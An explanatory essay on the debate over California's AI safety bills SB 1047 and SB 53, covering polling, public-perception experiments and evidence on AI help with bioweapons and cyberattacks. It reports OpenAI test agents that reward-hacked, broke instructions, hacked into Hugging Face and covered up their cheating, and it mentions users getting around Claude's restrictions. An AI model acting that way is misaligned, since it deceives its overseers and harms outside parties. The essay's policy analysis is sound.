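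Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, made a similar argument that fits the bill's text better. According to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, he said that people could support the bill without finding "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible. He added that AI could also cause more banal catastrophes, by helping hackers and foreign states take down infrastructure or by designing biological weapons.

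Wiener was describing the bill's purpose, and anyone could challenge him by pointing to the provision on autonomous conduct. Calvin's claim was only about what a supporter had to believe, so it holds even if the bill covers rogue AI. Someone who thinks rogue AI is nonsense can still want companies to test whether their models could help people make nerve agents.

Some reporters adopted the sponsors' description. In an August 26 article for Fortune, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, Brice (2024) introduced SB 1047 as a bill against the use of AI for "nefarious purposes", such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But five weeks later, when reporting the veto, Fortune (2024) instead described the legislation as "aiming to limit the most existential threats" of AI.

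### Are the named dangers speculative too?

On August 19, eight days after Wiener's reply, Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to the Speaker of the California Assembly to oppose the newly amended bill. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) now objected that it focused on "speculative misuse" over misuse that people could already demonstrate, such as scams and pornography made without consent. The word "existential" does not appear in their letter. They may have had other reasons for the new wording, but the shift to misuse that Wiener wanted helped little, because they still thought the bill was about things that might never happen.

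Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, agreed, telling KQED that the bill was "regulating hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". A critic at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, was less dismissive. The critic acknowledged "legitimate concerns around risks on the frontier" in an article, but argued that slowing AI down because of hypothetical risks had significant downsides.

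"Hypothetical" can mean two things here, the first being that a harm has never happened. In that sense every new kind of catastrophe is hypothetical until it first happens, so a legislature that waits for proof will always act too late to prevent the first. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, another group behind the bill, argued along these lines at a public meeting with Wiener. He said that using AI for terrorism was already illegal, but that this would not stop a terrorist organisation. Transformer's *Wiener* quotes him as saying that with some risks "you don't want to just sit around and wait" to send someone to jail afterwards.

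"Hypothetical" can also mean that nobody has shown a model to be capable of the harm. This is a better objection, because a laboratory can test for a capability before anyone gets hurt. SB 1047's supporters could reply that the bill required developers to run those tests, so doubt about the danger was a reason to pass it. Lofgren argued that the tests weren't good enough and that the bill would hold companies to standards that did not yet exist. Wiener pointed to a detailed draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and warned that a legislature waiting for complete clarity would never pass anything. By then they were arguing about when the science would be mature enough for a law, which doesn't depend on whether the danger sounds like science fiction.

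Lofgren and Eshoo also objected that a California law could not stop someone in another state from releasing a dangerous model online, so they wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make a weapon. In this argument, they treated AI-assisted weapons as a problem worth addressing and disputed only the remedy. The argument is strong for pathogens, because a person still needs materials and equipment to make them. But rules on physical tools would not help against an attack on a power grid, which may need only computers and an internet connection.

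### Was extinction the sponsors' real concern?

Some critics thought the sponsors had chosen weapons as a respectable cover for a fear of extinction. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* traced the bill to a movement with wealthy backers and a "doomsday prediction", and noted that the Center for AI Safety had received money from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, described that foundation's ties to effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in existential risk from AI. Garry Tan, head of the startup investor Y Combinator, responded "EA just doing EA things" to a list of the bill's supporters.

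Reason also quoted Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher, who said, "It almost seems like science fiction to see an actual bill like this." He was talking about the bill's existence, and he went on to ask for a narrower one on specific near-term harms. KQED reported that prominent people in the industry, including many who had raised safety concerns themselves, were dismissing the worries behind SB 1047 as science fiction.

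Listing more weapons can't answer this objection, because someone who suspects a disguise will see the list as part of it. Calvin's argument is the best reply. A voter can judge whether a company should test if its model can help with cyberattacks without knowing what worries the person proposing the test. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, likewise told Bloomberg that the bill focused on national security and critical infrastructure. He thought venture capitalists would probably oppose it "irrespective of its content".

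Critics could still reasonably find Wiener's letter evasive, because the Assembly committee had mentioned human extinction when it praised the bill in June. His argument would have been stronger if he had told Lofgren that the bill covered loss of control as well as misuse, but that the case for it did not depend on loss of control, the more disputed danger.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the bill's most famous supporters, had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. On the day of Lofgren's letter, they wrote to California's leaders with Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) opened by warning of "severe risks" from the next generation of AI and called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". "Severe risks" could cover several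 dangers, but a suspicious reader might take the phrase to include extinction because Hinton and Bengio had signed the earlier statement.

### Do present harms matter more?

This complaint is older than SB 1047. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and a Washington Post article that called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". In 2024 the bill's opponents suggested other priorities for legislators. Ng wanted a law against deepfake pornography. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI startup, told Goldman that he would rather discuss autonomous weapons, self-driving cars, or criminals who clone "your mom's voice to scam you out of five grand".

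Wiener reasonably told Goldman, "You can't do everything in one bill." Congress often packs proposals on one subject into a single large bill, he explained to Lofgren, but California's legislature votes on them one at a time. He listed nine other AI bills then before it, on subjects such as deepfakes of political candidates, sexual images and automated decisions. About 30 of the more than 50 AI bills that had started the session were still under consideration.

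The governor's own record supported him. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) said he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks posed by AI" in the previous 30 days. The legislature that passed SB 1047 had evidently addressed present harms too. This doesn't settle whether talk of catastrophe makes the public care less about those harms, which researchers can test with an experiment.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

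Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Newsom discussed SB 1047 in mid-September at a conference held by the software company Salesforce. He said he wanted to keep California's dominance in technology but also felt "a deep sense of responsibility to address some of those more extreme concerns", which he thought many people shared, including AI's strongest promoters. He admitted that this was "a difficult place to land".

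His veto message of September 29 did not mention science fiction, extinction or rogue AI. He listed "threats to critical infrastructure" among current risks, alongside deepfakes and online privacy. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He also disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, or no role for California in regulating AI's possible effects on national security.

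Most of Newsom's criticism concerned SB 1047's use of cost and computing power to decide which models to cover. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that the bill might therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a risky setting or for critical decisions. His concern about overlooking dangerous small models suggests that he didn't think the bill's dangers were imaginary.

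Newsom's remaining objection was about evidence. He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but he seems to have meant a study of what AI systems can do now and how quickly that is changing. He praised the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body within NIST, for developing guidance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Lofgren had used the same words in her letter to Wiener seven weeks earlier, and Newsom had adopted her standard, whether or not his staff took the wording from her. She welcomed the veto in the House Science Committee's *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), repeating that any framework for AI risk "should be based on empirical data".

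Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence "patently absurd", arguing that some of the world's leading AI minds had crafted it. That argument relies on the drafters' standing and doesn't supply the evidence. His complaint that Newsom's message treated the risks as urgent and then advised caution was more convincing.

Newsom asked a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill, to produce the missing analysis. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that the group would develop an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. The group published its final report in 2025. In a release on his next bill, Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted a passage from the report saying that evidence had grown for both "weapons risks for novices" and "loss of control concerns".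 The group thus mentioned together two dangers that Wiener had taken care to keep apart.

### What the polls asked

Several organisations polled voters on SB 1047 in 2024, with very different results. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for policies against catastrophic AI risk, ran several of the polls. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gave voters the supporters' warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons, then the opponents' case. After critics complained about the wording of earlier polls, AIPI wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

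For *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), YouGov polled registered voters nationwide on behalf of Economic Security Project Action, which backed the bill. The question included three possible catastrophes and no argument against the bill. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), the pollster Adam Rosenblatt told voters that the bill would create a new state agency and might drive companies and jobs away, but he named no danger that it was meant to prevent. He also warned of large fines for "small startup companies", although the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

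| Poll (2024) | Respondents | Dangers named | Arguments against | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | California voters | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Burden on small and open-source developers | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | None | New agency, fines on startups, lost jobs | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action, September 11–13 | 1,136 registered U.S. voters | Failure of the financial system or power grid, biological weapons | None | 78% | 12% |
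| AIPI with Ball, September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Harm to open-source AI, concentration of power | 62% | 25% |

Support was 50 points higher in the YouGov poll than in Rosenblatt's. Naming blackouts and bioweapons may not explain the gap, because the two polls also presented different arguments against the bill and surveyed different groups. Most respondents had probably never read the bill and were reacting to the paragraph they were shown. The poll by AIPI and Ball is the most informative of the four, since a sceptic helped to write it. It shows that a majority of likely voters in California would back the bill after hearing about weapons, cyberattacks and a reasonable case against it.

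Another AIPI poll, *Poll*, came closer to measuring whether voters found the dangers credible. In it, 70% of California voters agreed most with supporters who said that people might use future models for cyberattacks or to help develop biological weapons, while 16% agreed most with opponents who said that the bill would harm innovation and that its supporters were "fear-mongering". Voters who believed the warnings but also worried about innovation had no good option, so the result probably overstates how convincing people found the warnings.

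None of these questions described a model that escapes human control, so the polls don't show whether voters found bioweapons more believable than rogue AI, as Wiener's answer to Lofgren assumed. The closest evidence is from the same AIPI poll, in which 82% of voters supported requiring developers to be able to shut a model down in an emergency. But a shutdown is also useful against misuse, so this is weak evidence of what kind of emergency voters had in mind.

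### Experiments on how people hear AI risks

A message test from October 2025 compared weapons and existential risk directly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 people in the United States online. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. These choices let the researchers work out the relative strength of each message.

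Messages about jobs and children scored highest. Those about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth of the six.

The ranking is consistent with the sponsors' instinct that weapons are an easier subject than extinction. However, Trippenbach and colleagues were asking which messages would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative, not which ones people believed. A person may be sure that terrorists could misuse AI and still care more about losing a job. The paper's review of other surveys even suggests that the public takes loss of control fairly seriously, since around 60% of people in various polls said such scenarios concern them. The researchers also cite surveys in which the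 public rated catastrophic risks from AI as improbable, but people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely.

The best experimental evidence concerns the argument about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024, while SB 1047 was going through the legislature. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

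The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

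If talk of doom distracts people from immediate harms, those who read the existential headlines should have rated those harms lower. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed average ratings. Because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses at once, they adjusted their significance levels, and the verdicts below use the adjusted figures.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
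| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | Not measured this way | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | Not measured this way | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

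The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual level of statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. Worry about immediate harms stayed high whatever people had read. These results weaken the claim that warnings about catastrophe crowd out concern for bias or job losses, at least among members of the public who have just read a few headlines. The research did not measure whether legislators, who have limited time, neglect one bill while they argue over another.

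Hoes and Gilardi also found that people rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones, and AI as less capable of causing them, so Wiener had some reason to distance himself from "Terminator". Yet reading a few headlines about existential risk raised the capability rating by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so readers did not simply dismiss them. In Study 3, which used a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points and was not significant after adjustment.

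The experiment had no group that read about terrorists using AI to make a virus. The bills emphasise that kind of attack, which is neither a present harm nor a machine escaping human control. To find out whether this emphasis made the bills more credible, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to read versions of the same bill that name different dangers, then ask how realistic each version seemed. None of the polls and experiments on SB 1047 and AI risk described here did this.

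### Accepting the weapons and rejecting the rogue machine

By 2026 some sceptics of AI doom had accepted the dangers Wiener named but still dismissed the idea of machines that act for themselves. One example is an essay published that year in Breakthrough Journal by two writers who have spent much of their careers arguing against apocalyptic claims in the environmental movement. They describe AI systems as powerful tools that governments, criminals and others can use "to ill effect", and argue that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. A section heading, "Catastrophic, Not Existential", makes almost the same distinction as Wiener's letter to Lofgren.

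The writers are skeptical that AI may soon act "on its own motivations". They see no sign of volition in the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. In their account, the agents had learned to cheat because training rewarded cheating that nobody detected. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and a poorly secured test environment, with its usual safeguards switched off. The writers add that every high-profile incident has happened in a setting designed to test a model's limits, and that people have concluded much more from these incidents than the facts support.

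This is a sensible warning against reading human motives into software, but SB 1047's provision on autonomous conduct never required a model to have a will of its own. The essay reports that the agents violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating. It therefore rejects the film version of loss of control while describing an ordinary case, in which a system does what its developer told it not to do, whether or not it wants anything.

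## How good is the evidence for the dangers the bills name?

When Wiener called AI-assisted pathogens and blackouts "very tangible" in August 2024, no published experiment had shown that an AI model gave attackers much help with either. By late 2026 the evidence on cyberattacks was much stronger. There was also more evidence on biological weapons, but results differed depending on whether researchers tested people at a desk or in a laboratory.

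### What uplift compares

To measure uplift, researchers compare people who have the internet and an AI model with people who have only the internet, because an attacker without AI would still have search engines, scientific papers and videos. Comparing AI users with people who have no information at all would overstate how much the model helps.

People who debate AI policy often call this added danger *marginal risk*. Even a small uplift per person can matter when millions of people have access to the model. The baseline is also changing. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so researchers have to block these summaries for the comparison group.

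Uplift also depends on the user. A model might teach a novice a lot and an experienced virologist nothing, or it might speed up the virologist's work but give advice the novice can't understand. Executive Order 14110 referred to weapons made by non-experts, but SB 1047's weapons clause covered anyone. Experiments on novices therefore test the danger named in the order fairly directly, but only part of the danger named in the bill.

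### What legislators could know in 2024

Two organisations published experiments on biological weapons in early 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied whether chatbots helped small teams plan an attack. In its summary, RAND said that the large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) of the time "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack".

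The other experiment tested biology experts and students. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) found that GPT-4, then the company's best model, gave "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of their answers. OpenAI added that the effect was too small to be conclusive.

Neither study proved that the models were safe. Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that both had too many limitations to settle the question, and that researchers should treat them as a guide to designing better studies. RAND recruited only 15 groups. Both studies tested planning and written answers, so they couldn't show whether anyone would succeed in a laboratory.

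The evidence on hacking was no stronger. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. In April 2026, AISI wrote in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

Lofgren was therefore right to say in 2024 that scientific evidence for the catastrophes named in the bill was thin. Wiener's phrase "very tangible" suggested that someone had already measured the danger.

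### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that AI might supply all the missing steps for making a biological weapon within two to three years. Two years later, between June and August 2025, researchers ran the largest public test of novices in a laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know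 which group each person was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is almost no evidence that either group did better. With so few people finishing, the trial could also easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

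The researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean AI makes success about a quarter less likely, to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI provides some benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

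Other measures also suggest that AI helped a little. More people in the AI group completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and the group grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users' confidence in the models fell over the weeks.

These results surprised most specialists. In a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks. The forecasters included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

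| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once they knew the trial's results. They were then asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of AI users succeeded and only 5% of the others did. Their median estimate rose to 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%, even though the imagined uplift was fivefold. They evidently thought that lack of laboratory skill was only one of the obstacles a malicious person would face in causing a pandemic.

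### Why knowledge tests and laboratory trials disagree

Novices with AI do much better when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people without biology training difficult questions and computer-based problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

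Zhang and colleagues' groups were small, with ten people doing the written tests and 47 doing the programming tasks. The two studies are still compatible, because a right answer is enough to earn points on a test, while a novice in a laboratory also has to recognise that the answer is right, carry it out by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. Test questions written by experts also include the technical details a model needs, which a beginner may not know to mention.

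Even in the computer tests, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models. Hong and colleagues saw similar signs in the laboratory, where 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. In reflections published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, one of the trial's organisers warned that such trials might underestimate what models can do for people who have learned to use them well.

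Many readers of the trial attributed its result to the novices' lack of "tacit knowledge", biologists' term for skills that people learn by practice and can't easily get from text. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio studied the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Their reanalysis, from November 2026, suggests that weaknesses in the models also contributed to the result.

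One task required participants to choose materials and an approach on a computer before starting the manual work. The original data suggested that 56 of the 60 AI users who reached this point had chosen correctly, but only 12 finished the task. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Among people who started the manual work with a workable plan, the success rate was therefore about 41%, far higher than it had seemed. Bad advice from the models was a larger obstacle, and lack of practice a smaller one, than the headline result implied.

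According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it doesn't measure that uplift. Better answers would have helped some of the 31 people with unworkable plans, but nobody knows how many of them would then have failed in the lab. The trial's forecasters expected only 7% of AI users to succeed if someone repeated it with 2026 models.

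*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also written for SecureBio, goes further and argues that governments shouldn't rely on attackers' inexperience at all, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' results support part of this argument. More than half of the novices without AI grew cells successfully, a task that experts had expected them to find hard. But very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence, even though the trial had spared them the work of finding materials and setting up a laboratory.

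### Skilled attackers and the companies' own judgements

Experts with a laboratory and money may gain more from AI than novices. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, said that in such cases AI amplifies existing expertise, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage. The trial did not test whether experts gain more. METR noted that studies of expert teams would be much harder to run, because researchers would have to recruit the experts and decide what counts as success in work nobody has done before.

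The public therefore depends heavily on the companies' own assessments. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. In July 2026 it decided to treat Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. In June it had judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, though it said it was uncertain about this.

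In June, Anthropic placed a more powerful model, Claude Mythos 5, below CB-2, but found this much less clear than for earlier models and thought that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also placed the later Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that decision, pointed out that Anthropic relied on evaluations that take a lot of human work, and knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

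These judgements are consistent with the laboratory trial. Anthropic was assessing models released about a year later, and a company can treat a model as dangerous because it can't rule the danger out. Anthropic had done something similar in 2025. Zhang and colleagues recount that trials showing notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring bioweapons contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Participants in Hong's trial had access to that model and still completed the core tasks no more often. A company's threshold finding is best read as a precautionary decision by people who have seen more evidence than they can publish and who also have a product to sell.

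Models other than chatbots also matter here. In August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that AI models trained on genetic data had helped to compose complete working genomes, 16 of which became viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. This gives some support to Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 overlooked smaller, specialised models, although designing a virus that kills bacteria is a long way from designing one that harms people.

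Cases of attempted misuse are hard to interpret. Digi24 reported that Anthropic had found five cases in which researchers tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. It also reported that some users got around Claude's restrictions, but legitimate laboratories do similar research to prepare for pandemics. Police in India investigated a suspected plot in which a doctor and others had allegedly asked chatbots about the poison ricin, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a weapons project by itself.

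None of these cases came close to the mass casualties in SB 1047's weapons clause. The biological danger was a reasonable forecast in 2024 and remains one in late 2026. Researchers now know that models can give expert-level answers, but they have not shown that those answers let a novice finish the work, and they have published very little on what models do for experts. The danger is not well documented, but the evidence is enough to justify testing, and Britain has responded by putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab.

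### Simulated networks and real ones

Hacking skills are easier to test than bioweapons skills, because the whole attack takes place on computers. AISI gives models exercises that require breaking into a system and retrieving hidden data. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them.

AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model has to link many steps into one attack. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The model got stuck on a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves technology used to control industrial equipment.

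AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the company network in three of ten attempts. Before these two models, AISI had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both models exceeded that trend, though the estimate is uncertain because AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more.

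AISI noted that the model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it could break in. Nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Real infrastructure adds further obstacles. A power company may isolate its control equipment from its office network, and its engineers may be able to run some of it by hand. An intruder who reaches the controls still has to cause damage that the operators can't quickly reverse. Whether a blackout costs $5 million or $500 million depends mostly on how many people lose power and for how long, and tests on simulated networks don't measure either. But some real systems are badly defended, and an attacker can choose the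 weakest.

The ranges also don't measure uplift, since AISI didn't compare people who had the model with people who had only the internet. Skilled hackers could already do what Mythos Preview did, but the model lets someone without those skills do it cheaply and repeatedly. The missing comparison matters less for SB 1047's cyber clause than it would for biology, because the clause covered attacks that a model conducts itself, which the ranges test.

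### OpenAI's "Critical" designation

OpenAI went further than AISI in September 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

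On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for its forthcoming model, Astra. It confirmed the designation, its first at that level, on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI tested Astra partly on ordinary software instead of simulated networks. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and exploited two more that were previously unknown. In assessments led by experts, the model also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

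This is stronger evidence than a score on a simulated network, because people rely on such software every day. It still doesn't show an attack on a working power grid or bank with staff defending it. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided the result, and outsiders can't yet check most of the work. Mythos had already raised the suspicion that companies exaggerate danger to advertise their products. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) noted that sceptics had pointed to GPT-5.5, which performed about as well on a range of tests. That comparison undermines the idea that Mythos was unique, but it also means that two companies had built models with these abilities. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release at its own expense, which makes advertising a less likely motive.

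The danger a model poses to the public depends partly on how companies restrict access to its abilities. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and reported that the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards. These limits work less well once anyone can download a similar model. AISI found that such open models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed, but warned that this might not hold for the recent jumps in ability.

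Defenders also gain from these models. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several of them on a copy of its own research platform and found real faults, including one that would have let attackers impersonate other users. Whether attackers or defenders gain more will depend on how quickly organisations fix the faults that models find. Quick fixes are difficult for power and water companies, which often can't shut down equipment to update it.

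The cyber danger is now much better demonstrated than the biological one. In 2024 Wiener was warning about models that could barely hack. By late 2026 models could carry out long attacks on weak networks and break into well-protected software, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a real company, during a test. But neither AISI's results nor OpenAI's include an attack that shut down critical infrastructure, killed anyone or came near $500 million in damage.

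## How did state laws define catastrophic risk after the SB 1047 veto?

In January 2025 Wiener introduced another bill on frontier models, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since adopted SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The definition includes catastrophes caused by a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. SB 1047's definition of critical harm had no such clause, although that bill would have imposed much heavier duties.

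### What the expert report contributed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study frontier models. In their final report, published in June 2025, they recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as near-term priorities. A month later, Wiener amended SB 53 to include the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

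The law adopts key elements of the report, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) noted. A frontier developer, meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them.

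SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. A company that promises in its framework to hold back any model above a certain level of danger must do so, or change the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't ban the release of a dangerous model or require developers to be able to shut one down. SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) called the "stricter version", would have done both.

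The report also helped to answer Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 was not based on an analysis of what AI systems can do. He could hardly dismiss the work of his own experts, who had found growing evidence for loss of control as well as for weapons. The findings that open SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), cite the report as reflecting advances in AI "that could pose potential catastrophic risk". They name "hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", whereas SB 1047's findings gave only weapons as examples.

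Some of the sponsors of Wiener's SB 53 were different from those of SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists them as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The list does not include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organisation had published the extinction statement, so opponents had less reason to describe SB 53 as a law to stop robots from causing human extinction.

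### The definition, part by part

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if it meets five conditions:

- It is "foreseeable and material".
- It comes from something the developer does with a frontier model, whether building, storing, using or deploying it.
- That activity would "materially contribute" to the harm.
- The harm would be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of lost or damaged property, in a single incident.
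- In that incident, the model provides expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

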